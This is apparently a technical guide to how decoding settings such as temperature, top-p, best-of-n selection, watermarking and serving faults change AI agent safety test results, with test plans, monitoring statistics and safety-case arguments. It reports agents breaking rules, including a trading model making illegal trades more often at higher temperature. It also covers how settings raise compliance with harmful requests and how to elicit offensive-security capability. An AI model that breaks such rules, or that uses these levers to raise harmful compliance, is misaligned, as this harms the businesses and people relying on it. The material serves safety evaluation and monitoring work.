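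3. **Log and label the rejected candidates.** They show whether the scorer favours unsafe outputs. If 1% of candidates are unsafe, about 149 of 1,000 sets of 16 will contain at least one. A scorer indifferent to safety would select an unsafe candidate about ten times. If the system does so 60 times, the scorer is making it less safe. Bhandari and colleagues used a similar comparison with random choice to find out which kinds of action their selectors favoured.

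4. **Include tasks with no acceptable way to finish.** Check whether the system stops or asks for help, and how often it accepts the least bad candidate. Report these cases separately.

5. **Repeat the test when n or the scorer changes.** A new scorer can change the agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same, and so can an edit to the scorer's instructions. For final answers, a tester can estimate the effect of a smaller n by choosing random subsets of the logged candidates and applying the selection rule again. This doesn't work for an agent that selects an action at every step, because a different early choice leads to a different record and different later candidates. That agent needs new runs.

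## Matching the tested settings to the deployed ones

An agent can pass a well-run safety test and still fail in use because the decoding settings in the test (the *tested settings*) differ from those the agent runs with when it does real work (the *deployed settings*).

### How mismatches arise

Most mismatches start with a sensible decision about the test.

**Greedy decoding for reproducibility.** A tester sets T = 0 so that others can repeat the result, and the company then deploys the agent at T = 1. The test understates the risk if the violation is the less likely option and overstates it if the violation is the more likely one. The trading model described earlier, for example, rarely made the illegal trade at T = 0 but made it about half the time at T = 0.6.

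Running one sample per prompt saves money and still gives a fair estimate of the average over many prompts, but the result for each prompt can mislead. If an agent fails on a case 30% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of making the case look safe and a 30% chance of making it look as if it always fails. If the developer then changes the instructions for the cases that failed and retests each one once, a case like this that the change didn't affect still has a 70% chance of appearing fixed.

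A benchmark may run every model at T = 0.7 so that the scores are comparable, but an agent deployed at T = 1 may break rules more or less often than its score suggests. A fixed temperature can also disadvantage some models, such as the coding model mentioned earlier that did much better at T = 1 than at T = 0. The benchmark's temperature may have no effect on the newest Claude and Gemini models.

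Some products run several attempts in parallel and return the best one, or combine them into one answer. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 30% of attempts. A product that makes eight independent attempts and can recognise a correct solution would solve it 94% of the time, so a test with one attempt per task badly understates what its users can do. If the test reports pass@8 and the product makes only one attempt, the test overstates it.

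As with best-of-n, parallel sampling can make rule-breaking more or less likely depending on how the product selects its answer, and the provider may not publish the selection rule. If a company offers parallel sampling as a separate mode, the tester should treat it as a separate product and test it through the same interface customers use.

### Likely behaviour and maximum capability

The right settings depend on what the test is for. A test of likely behaviour estimates how often the agent will refuse, break a rule or make a dangerous mistake in normal use, so it should use the deployed settings, as Yagubyan did in the study of repeated tool calls.

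A test of maximum capability measures what someone could achieve with the model if they tried hard, for example in attacking a computer network. The tester should search for the strongest settings, because poor ones make the model look less capable than it is. This search is part of *elicitation*, which means getting a trained model to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, explains in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that identifying dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

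The two kinds of test can require different settings for the same agent. If a shop's refund agent runs at T = 0.3, a test of whether it follows the approval rule should use the same value. But a test of whether the underlying model can write working attack code should also try other values, because an attacker with access to the model wouldn't have to use the shop's settings.

The right way to score repeated samples also depends on whether the user can recognize a correct answer. An attacker can easily check whether an exploit works, so pass@k is a good measure of what k attempts would achieve. Someone asking for help with a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which of five answers is correct. Pass@5 would then overstate the help they get, and the average score or a majority vote would be a better measure.

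### Temperature and top-p in security agents

Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, show how settings can affect a capability score. They tested a system of cooperating agents on 50 "capture the flag" challenges, where the solver must find a hidden string by breaking a program, a website or a code. Each score counts the challenges solved on the first attempt. The standard settings were T = 1, top-p = 1 and a limit of 4,096 output tokens, and the researchers varied each one.

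| Setting varied | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard settings) | 38 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Best at T = 1, with 38 | Best at T = 0.6, with 21 |
| Top-p, from 0.25 to 1 | 32–34 up to 0.85, and 38 at 1 | Best at 0.9, with 21 |
| Output limit of 8,192 tokens | Below 38 | 10 |

Testing Claude only at a top-p of 0.85 or below would have produced a success rate of 64–68% instead of 76%. For GPT-4.1, temperature and top-p made almost no difference, but doubling the output limit halved the score. A search for the strongest settings should therefore include the output limit, even though the limit does not affect how the software picks a token.

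Shao and colleagues suggest that more randomness helps a strong model explore, but the evidence is weak because they report only one attempt per challenge. Suppose Claude solved 33 challenges at a lower top-p, and all 33 were among the 38 it solved at the standard settings. The whole difference would then come from five challenges. If top-p had no effect, all five would favor the same setting by chance about one time in 16. Claude's best score is 38 for each of the three settings, always at the standard value. If all three comparisons reuse the same set of attempts at those values, one lucky set could have produced all three peaks.

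Searching for the best settings can also overstate a model's capability. If Claude had a 66% chance of solving each challenge, whatever the temperature, its expected score would be 33 out of 50 at each of the six temperatures, but the highest of the six scores would average about 37. The effect would be smaller with real challenges, which vary in difficulty. The usual remedy is to choose the settings on some tasks and report the score on others.

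*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends such a split. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the final-score tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. With 50 challenges, the final score would rest on only 10 to 15, so each would need several runs.

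### What rules and guidance require

**The EU Code of Practice** is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. The chapter covers models, not the systems other companies build with them, so a shop with a refund agent has no duties under it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

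The chapter's provisions on testing and reporting do not name temperature or top-p. They come closest in these places:

- Appendix 3.2 requires providers to minimise the risk of understating a model's abilities, and gives adapting "test-time compute" as one example of how. (This means the computation a model uses when it answers, which grows with the number of samples.) Providers also have to match the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. The examples given for expected use are tools and scaffolding, the software around a model.
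- Measure 7.3 requires a provider's report to explain how it ran each evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across evaluation settings.
- Measure 7.6 requires an updated report if the provider has reason to believe that its safety justification no longer holds. An increase in computation during use is one example of a change that could have this effect.
- The glossary suggests disclosing "environmental parameters" and repeating tests under different conditions as ways to show that results are sound.

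A regulator could reasonably interpret these phrases as covering temperature, but none of them expressly requires a provider to state it. The wording of Measure 7.6 also fits a move from one sample to 16 better than a change in temperature, because taking more samples clearly increases computation. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 doesn't, so it would trigger an update only if the provider noticed a material change in what the model does.

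**STREAM** is a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) summarises it in a checklist. Under the checklist, reports should include the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, results under alternative conditions and a sufficiently detailed description of the elicitation techniques. No sampling setting is named, but a report that gave the temperature and top-p under "elicitation" and a temperature comparison under "alternative conditions" would fit the checklist well.

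**NIST AI 800-2** is voluntary draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The announcement does not mention sampling settings, but the International Network refers readers to the draft for more detail on the settings that influence a model's outputs, so the draft evidently covers them in some form.

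The International Network's guidance, published in July 2026, is the most explicit. It tells evaluators to document and justify their choices of temperature, top-p and top-k, and to report the reasoning effort, the provider that served the model, and how they combined repeated trials into a score, for example by pass@k or majority vote. It says evaluators should score every model's outputs in the same way, but may use different generation settings for each model if the aim is to find its best performance.

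This guidance deals with temperature the most clearly, but it is mainly about capability. It excludes refusal tests, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and tests of agents, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. Temperature matters most for an agent's safety in these excluded tests.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish their own safety tests in *system cards*, also called model cards or model reports. McCaslin and colleagues found in 2025 that these cards often omitted basic details of the test methods. They attributed this partly to several teams running tests on tight release schedules.

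Some developers disclose the number of attempts used in their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' disclosures with the EU Code's Appendix 3.2, found that one developer reported pass@5 results in some tests related to weapons of mass destruction. The same developer adapted test-time compute in cyber tests, for example through flexible token limits. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, discussed earlier, gave prompt-injection results for one attempt and for 200. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. Neither comparison covers the models released in late 2026.

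A reader of a newer card should look for the temperature and truncation, the number of samples per prompt, the rule for combining those samples, and whether the developer tested any parallel mode separately. The temperature matters even for models whose customers can't change it, because the developer may have run its safety tests at a different temperature from the one fixed in the public API.

### A test plan for one agent

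Suppose a software company sells a refund agent to shops. The company runs an open-weight model on its own servers at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, with one sample per step. Each shop can set the temperature anywhere from 0 to 1.2 but can't change the top-p. A violation is a payment above the approval limit that no manager has approved, and the company will accept a violation rate of at most 1%.

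The company can afford 2,000 runs. It writes 50 test claims that need approval and divides the runs as follows:

- **1,200 runs at the deployed settings**, or 24 per claim.
- **400 runs at neighbouring values**, with 100 each at T = 0.5, T = 0.9, top-p of 0.90 and top-p of 1. The top-p runs show what a configuration mistake could do.
- **200 runs at the extremes that shops can choose**, with 100 each at T = 0 and T = 1.2.
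- **200 runs in reserve.**

Before starting, the company decides which results would trigger more tests. One is three or more violations in the 100 runs at any settings other than the deployed ones. Another is three or more violations on a single claim at the deployed settings.

The first trigger reliably catches only large changes. If the true rate at a neighbouring setting is 5%, the 100 runs have an 88% chance of producing at least three violations. At 2%, the chance is 32%. If the rate is 0.5% at all six settings, there is about an 8% chance that at least one sets off a false alarm.

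The results might look like this, with upper bounds calculated as if all runs were independent:

| Settings | Runs | Violations | Rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 0.7, top-p 0.95 (deployed)** | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% | 0.98% |
| T = 0.5, top-p 0.95 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| T = 0.9, top-p 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.7% |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.90 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| T = 0.7, top-p 1 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.7% |
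| T = 0, top-p 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 6.2% |
| T = 1.2, top-p 0.95 | 100 | 7 | 7% | 12.7% |

The company should report each row separately. Pooling all 1,800 runs would give a violation rate of 0.9%, which doesn't match any agent a shop uses. If the company knows which settings shops choose, it can weight the rows accordingly. If agents handle 90% of refunds at T = 0.7 and 10% at T = 1.2, the expected rate is 1.15%, more than twice the rate at the deployed settings alone.

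The report should also break down the violations by claim. Suppose five of the six violations at the deployed settings came from one claim, in which the customer says a manager has already agreed. The agent fails on that claim in 5 of 24 runs, or 21%, even though the overall average meets the limit. This sets off the second trigger. The company should change the agent's instructions, then write and test several new claims of the same type. Both violations at T = 0 also came from this claim, but they add little evidence because two greedy runs of one claim are often nearly identical.

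Repeated runs of the same claim aren't fully independent evidence about new claims, so the upper bounds in the table are too optimistic for a shop whose customers make different claims. A generalised linear mixed model can account for this by estimating the variation between claims separately from the variation between runs. In AI 800-3, NIST applied this method to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and reported that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

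The seven violations at T = 1.2 set off the first trigger. More runs there would add little, because a true rate below 3% would rarely produce seven violations in 100 runs. The company could instead use its reserve at T = 1 to see whether that is a safe upper limit for shops. If all 200 runs were safe, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 1.5%. The company would need about 100 more safe runs to bring the bound down to its limit of 1%.

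The plan is simpler for an agent on Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 3.6 Flash, because the company can't vary the temperature or top-p. It can spend most of the testing budget on runs at the provider's settings and use the rest to compare effort or thinking levels.

### Too many combinations

Testing every combination of settings is impractical. Six temperatures, five values of top-p, three of top-k, four sample counts, three selection rules and three thinking levels make 3,240 combinations. At 300 runs each, a full test would take 972,000 runs.

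A test of likely behaviour has to cover far fewer combinations, only those that the product allows. Some of those are equivalent. At T = 0, for example, top-p and top-k make no difference, because truncation never removes the most likely token. A company can reduce the number further by restricting what users can change. In the plan above, capping the temperature at 0.9 would be much easier for the company than proving that 1.2 is safe.

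Changing one setting at a time can miss failures that depend on two settings together. In the three-token example, with temperature applied before truncation, the probability of compliance is zero at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. Raising only the temperature to 1.2 leaves it at zero, and raising only the top-p to 0.999 increases it to 2%. Raising both increases it to 3.6%. If users can change several settings, the plan should therefore include a few runs that combine the highest temperature with the weakest truncation.

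The objection is stronger against tests of maximum capability, because an attacker isn't limited to the combinations a product offers. Testers can never show that they have found the strongest settings, so they should report their best score as a lower bound on what the model can do. They should also list the settings they tried, so that others can judge how thorough the search was.

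## Detecting changes in sampling after release

A safety test measures an agent as it ran on the day of the test. A provider can later change how its software samples tokens while the model's name and weights stay the same. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it added a text watermark to Claude. Sampling can also change because of a fault in the provider's software or because a customer moves to another host of the same open model.

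### How Claude's watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that can be detected with a secret key. On 14 August, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced one for future Claude models, to comply with the EU's AI Act. On 3 November, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 also carried it. By early December, the list of watermarked models in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* went back as far as Claude Opus 3. A team that tested an agent on Sonnet 4.6 in July therefore tested it without the watermark, which was added without changing the model's name.

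Ordinary sampling uses an arbitrary random number to choose among the likely tokens. The watermark replaces that number with one computed from the key and the few words that come before. Anthropic describes its method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google uses on Gemini. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, set out how SynthID-Text chooses each token:

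1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a number called the seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament.
3. The software draws candidates from the model's own probabilities. A three-round tournament needs eight, and the same token can appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and chance settles ties. The last one left becomes the next token.

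With one round, a token's probability p becomes

p′ = p × (1 + g − ḡ)

where g is the token's score and ḡ is the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier three-token example, compliance has a probability of 2% at T = 1. If compliance scores 1 and the other two tokens score 0, its probability rises to 3.96%. If the scores are the other way round, it falls to 0.04%. Averaged over all possible seeds, it is still exactly 2%. Dathathri and colleagues call a scheme with this property *non-distortionary*. They also describe a version with more than two candidates per match, which is easier to detect but does change the average.

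The watermark's published algorithm uses only token probabilities, so it treats important and trivial choices alike. It has the most effect where the model is undecided. Anthropic presents it as acting on low-stakes choices, such as whether to call the weather "overcast" or "grey", but it could also affect an agent's choice between paying a claim and asking for approval.

### Tests of the watermark's effects

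Anthropic reports that it found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text in internal tests. It also cites Google's live experiment on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its support article reports a test of refusals, rule-breaking or tool use by agents. Quality ratings are a poor substitute for such tests because a rare unsafe action would hardly change them.

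Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, did test refusals. They used open models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, 3,819 harmful prompts and 680 harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse. The main tests ran at T = 1 with two watermarking schemes:

- **KGW** uses the preceding tokens to mark part of the vocabulary as "green", then adds a constant to the logit of every green token. Suppose the constant is 2 and a quarter of tokens are green. In the three-token example, compliance rises to 13.1% if it is the only green token, and falls to 0.3% if it is the only one that isn't green. The average over all markings is about 3.5%, so this scheme distorts the probabilities.
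- **Gumbel** adds random-looking noise, computed from the key and the preceding tokens, to the logarithm of each token's probability and takes the highest total. In theory, it leaves the average probabilities unchanged.

The effects differed greatly between the four main models:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Fell | Rose 14.2% with KGW, 43.5% with Gumbel |
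| Qwen2-7B | Rose 1.2% with KGW, 3.9% with Gumbel | Fell 7.0% with KGW, 9.1% with Gumbel |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | Rose | Stable |

Phi-3-Mini had merely become more cautious, but it would have looked safer in a test that used only harmful prompts. Two larger models, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B, gave more unsafe answers under both schemes.

To counter the watermark's effect, Verma and colleagues generate several watermarked responses per prompt and keep the one a reward model scores highest (best-of-n). Two to four candidates per prompt largely restored safety, truthfulness and the balance of refusals. However, they compared these selected responses with single responses from the unwatermarked model. Best-of-n with a good scorer would probably improve that model too, so the recovery doesn't show that selection removes the watermark's effect.

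### Whether the study applies to Claude

The KGW results are weak evidence about Claude, because Anthropic's method doesn't add anything to the logits. The Gumbel results are more relevant, because the computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised the Gumbel scheme, and Anthropic says its watermark belongs to a family that goes back to a 2022 proposal of his. Gumbel produced the largest change in the table, even though it should not change average probabilities.

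One possible reason is that Verma and colleagues modified the standard Gumbel scheme. That scheme always gives the same output for the same prompt and key, which makes best-of-n useless, so they added a second random draw. When a token with probability 0.9 has one alternative, the extra draw lowers its probability to about 0.816, as would raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.5. Results from this version don't apply to a non-distortionary watermark.

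Another possible reason, which could apply to Claude, is that the theoretical guarantee is an average over many keys, while a deployed system may use only one. If every reply starts after the same few formatting tokens, a single key could push the first word of every reply in the same direction. Verma and colleagues themselves attribute the Gumbel results to the scheme's limits on randomness.

Claude is also a much stronger model than any in the study, and Anthropic would probably have noticed a change as large as Phi-3-Mini's. A rise in rule-breaking from 1% to 2% would be much easier to miss. The study is a good reason to repeat an agent's safety tests, but it isn't evidence that the watermark has made Claude less safe.

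Some customers can run a rough test of whether the watermark affects refusals. Anthropic warns that text from Sonnet 4.6 and five other older models may lack the watermark if a request sets a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. A tester could compare Sonnet 4.6's refusals at its default temperature of 1 with those at 0.99, which barely changes the probabilities but may turn the watermark off. A clear difference would suggest that the watermark affects refusals. Finding no difference would prove little, because the watermark may have stayed on, and Anthropic has so far given only selected organisations access to the detector that could check this.

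### Repeated samples under one key

Anthropic compares the watermark to a board game in which players, instead of rolling dice, take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen digit. If they always started at the same digit, they would get the same moves in every game. Repeated requests with an identical prompt are closer to this case, because the key and the preceding tokens are the same when each reply begins.

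In the extreme case, the key and the prompt would fully determine the output. An agent with a 2% chance of compliance would comply every time on about 2% of prompts and never on the rest. The average across prompts would be correct, but running one prompt 20 times would give no more information than running it once. The flip rate would be zero, and voting or best-of-n would have only one distinct candidate to choose from.

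Claude is unlikely to give identical replies to the same prompt, since users who asked for a second version would soon notice. SynthID-Text keeps some ordinary randomness because it draws candidate tokens at random. But Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the configuration they tested somewhat reduces variety between responses. Anthropic's two articles don't state whether Claude has the same reduction in variety or how often the key changes.

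Even a weak dependence affects the statistics. If n samples of one prompt have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent samples. With n = 300 and ρ = 0.01, that is about 75. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 4% on the failure rate instead of 1%. Testers can protect themselves by using many different prompts with a few samples each. They can also draw 50 replies to one prompt and count how many begin with the same sentence, then repeat the count after a provider announces a change.

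A watermark could also mislead the earlier check for whether a service applies the requested temperature, which used a prompt with two answers in a 60:40 ratio. A watermark with a fixed key could raise or lower that ratio for any one prompt, so averaging over several wordings is better.

### Serving faults

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's responses worse in August and early September of that year. One sent some requests to servers meant for a different context length. It affected about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies.

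The third fault affected token selection directly. Claude's software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. Different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens first. After engineers removed an earlier workaround that had hidden the problem, the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

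This fault is bad for safety because refusal is usually the most likely response to a harmful request. If the software dropped refusal in the three-token example, the chance of compliance would rise from 2% to 20%. But if the fault affected only one request in 100, the overall compliance rate would rise only to 2.18%, and few tests would detect the change.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not reveal the problem because, the company says, they weren't sensitive enough and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Reports from users helped its engineers find the faults. Anthropic has since replaced the approximate method with an exact one and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also warned that the correction might slightly change sampling near the top-p threshold.

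Other faults occur outside the model's servers. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding agent to three product changes that did not affect the API. InfoQ (2026) reports that internal evaluations missed all three. A customer testing only the model through the API would have missed them too, so regression tests should run the complete agent.

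### Differences between hosts

Many companies host the same open-weight models, and their versions don't always behave alike. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, investigated reports of odd benchmark scores for them. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these scores to misused decoding parameters. Moonshot's own API now enforces a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. The company still found widespread differences between its API and those of other hosts.

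Moonshot therefore published a set of checks for hosts. The first confirms that a host enforces the required sampling parameters. Another measures whether the model calls tools in the same situations as on Moonshot's API and whether the calls have the correct format. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

Sampling is only one possible cause of such differences. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* links tool-calling problems with Kimi K2 to outdated chat templates, the rules for turning a conversation into the text the model reads. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of a single model can offer different variants and context lengths. Some hosts replace the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days and found several lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the host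 Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

A customer who can run their own copy of the open model can compare the host's responses with that copy's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that takes one response per prompt from the host and several from the customer's copy, then ranks the host's response among the others by score. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. A mismatch doesn't prove that the host is cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that differences in serving software alone could produce a mismatch in a similar test. It also found that that test did no better than chance when a host swapped the model on only 20% of requests.

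### A monitoring procedure

An operator can look for harmful changes by repeating a fixed test:

1. Choose several hundred tasks that cover the agent's important rules, and keep the instructions, tools and starting data the same in every round.
2. Run the complete agent many times to establish its normal violation rate. Spread the runs over several days, because some faults affect only certain servers or hours.
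3. Repeat the test every week, and whenever the provider, host or agent framework announces a change. Start a new session for each run. Anthropic's routing fault tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so one long session could miss a fault or exaggerate it.
4. If a language model judges the results, have it label a stored set of old outputs again in every round. If those labels change, the judge has changed.
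5. Set the alarm threshold in advance. After an alarm, repeat the whole round before drawing a conclusion.

Suppose the normal violation rate is 1% and the operator wants to notice a rise to 2%. If the runs are independent and the operator knows the normal rate accurately, the options include:

| Runs per round | Violations that raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 1% | Chance of an alarm at 2% |
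|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 or more | 3.3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 16 or more | 4.8% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 32 or more | 0.8% | 92% |

With 300 runs, the operator would miss the rise more often than not. False alarms would occur two or three times a year with 1,000 runs a week, and about once every two and a half years with 2,000.

An operator who has only one earlier round to compare with needs more runs, because chance affects both results. The number needed in each round is about

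n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. With rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 1,830.

Keyed randomness can make these figures too optimistic. Suppose the 2,000 runs consist of 500 tasks with four runs each, and all four runs of a task always give the same result. The chance of a false alarm would then rise from 0.8% to about 13%. Running 2,000 different tasks once each avoids this problem.

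### Cheaper signs of a change

Changes in common behaviour take far fewer runs to detect than changes in rare failures. About 150 runs give an 80% chance of detecting that an agent's rate of making a particular choice has risen from 50% to 60%. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this by offering a model several tools that do the same job and comparing how often it picks each one. The paper predicted that tool choices would be less sensitive than exact wording to changes in a host's system instruction.

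Even cheaper methods use a single token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares the average log probabilities of one output token over time. The method can detect a single step of further training, but works only if the service returns those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* instead uses prompts on which the model's first token varies even at T = 0. Checking one hosted model every hour this way would cost about $0.52 a year. The newest Claude and Gemini models don't allow T = 0, so their customers would need a method that works at the provider's temperature.

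These checks show that something has changed, but not whether the agent has become less safe. An operator could run one every day and start the full safety test when it detects a change.

Records of real work can reveal a change sooner than either kind of test. If an agent handles 10,000 claims a day that need approval, and the share it pays without approval rises from 1% to 2%, it will make about 200 unapproved payments a day instead of 100, which would be obvious by the first evening. A weekly test could leave the problem unnoticed for six more days. But the claims also change from week to week, so the operator would still need the fixed test to find out whether the agent had changed or only the claims.

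## Deciding what a safety case should say about decoding

After testing an agent and arranging to monitor it, a company still has to decide whether the evidence justifies using it. Engineers in other industries answer this question with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that use them. AI developers have begun to write similar documents and must decide how much to say about temperature, truncation and selection rules.

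### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims that people can check. For the shop's refund agent, the main claim might be that customers almost never receive more than £200 without a manager's approval. Two smaller claims could support it: the agent rarely attempts such a payment, and the payment service blocks nearly all attempts. Each needs evidence, such as test runs of the agent and trial payments through the service, and an argument for why that evidence is good enough, such as why the refund requests in the tests resemble those from real customers.

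*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a founding paper on the subject, names four components:

- **Argument:** an explanation of why the evidence is relevant and sufficient.
- **Evidence:** support for the claims, with the assumptions clearly stated.
- **Objectives:** claims about outcomes. "The system is safe enough" qualifies, but a statement that the developer used the best available tests does not, because it describes a process.
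- **Scope:** the conditions under which the argument holds.

Decoding settings affect both the evidence in a safety case and its scope. A safety case based on tests at T = 0.7 holds only if the deployed agent also runs at T = 0.7 or the difference doesn't matter.

### What developers do now

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described two documents that guide its decisions about releasing a model. The Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers the design and effectiveness of the protections. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a commitment by Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

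OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model makes attempts and learns from their scores. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

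*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety case for a training run. The case must cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Another team member then writes a dissent report, after looking for flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond, and any of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run.

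By the time OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, it had introduced safety cases and divided a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

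卜's summary of the September guidelines doesn't mention temperature or any other decoding setting. OpenAI could record them with little extra work, because the guidelines already require tamper-proof records of agents' interactions in training, evaluation and internal use. Someone writing a dissent report could also ask which settings the tests used.

No regulator seems likely to demand this soon. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

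### The argument for including decoding

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety case concerns a system in use.
2. Decoding settings are part of that system.
3. Decoding settings can change the system's failure rate.
4. Evidence gathered under one setting therefore does not by itself support a claim about another.

The premise that a safety case concerns a system in use fits the refund agent well. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes a standard definition under which a case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". But some cases concern a training run, as OpenAI's September guidelines do, and others rest on the claim that a model cannot do something, such as write a working cyberattack. Evidence for that kind of claim has to come from a test of the model's maximum capability, so the settings in one product matter little.

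A safety case has to specify the conditions of use as well as the system, so it has to cover temperature even if temperature is considered part of how people use the system.

Decoding settings can change how often an agent fails, but only testing can show how much they change it for a particular agent. The best evidence is the trading scenario described earlier, in which DeepSeek V3.1 made illegal trades much more often at T = 0.6 than at T = 0. However, that scenario tests one scripted decision, and temperature made little difference in several economic experiments. The case for including selection rules is stronger, since a scorer that gives forbidden actions higher scores will pick them more often when it has more candidates.

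A company can sometimes supply an argument that uses results at one decoding setting to limit the risk at another. For example, best-of-n sampling can't make any output more than n times as likely. If at most 0.1% of single outputs are unsafe, at most 0.4% will be unsafe when a scorer picks the best of four drawn at the same temperature, however bad the scorer is. This limit isn't useful for an agent that chooses among four actions at every step, because the factor of four applies again at each step. Changing the temperature has no comparable limit for long outputs.

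A company should describe the instructions and customer messages it tested, as well as the temperature, because all of them can change the failure rate. The wording of the trading scenario, for instance, changed DeepSeek's violation rate even more than temperature did. The company can't control what customers write and can only test a representative sample, but it can usually control its decoding settings or at least record them, which takes a few lines.

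### Objections

**Some models refuse at every temperature.** Three models stayed near zero violations throughout the trading sweep. This is good evidence that temperature matters little for those models in that scenario, but getting it required testing them at different temperatures. A company with a similar result for its own agent should report it in the safety case, in a sentence or two. Until someone has tested the agent, these three models' results don't justify leaving decoding out.

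The objection that the provider fixes the settings is partly right. On the newest Claude and Gemini models, a customer can't set the temperature wrongly, so the safety case doesn't need to cover a range of temperatures. But the provider can still change how it samples, as Anthropic did when it added a watermark to models already in use, and the operator still controls voting, reranking, retries and reasoning effort.

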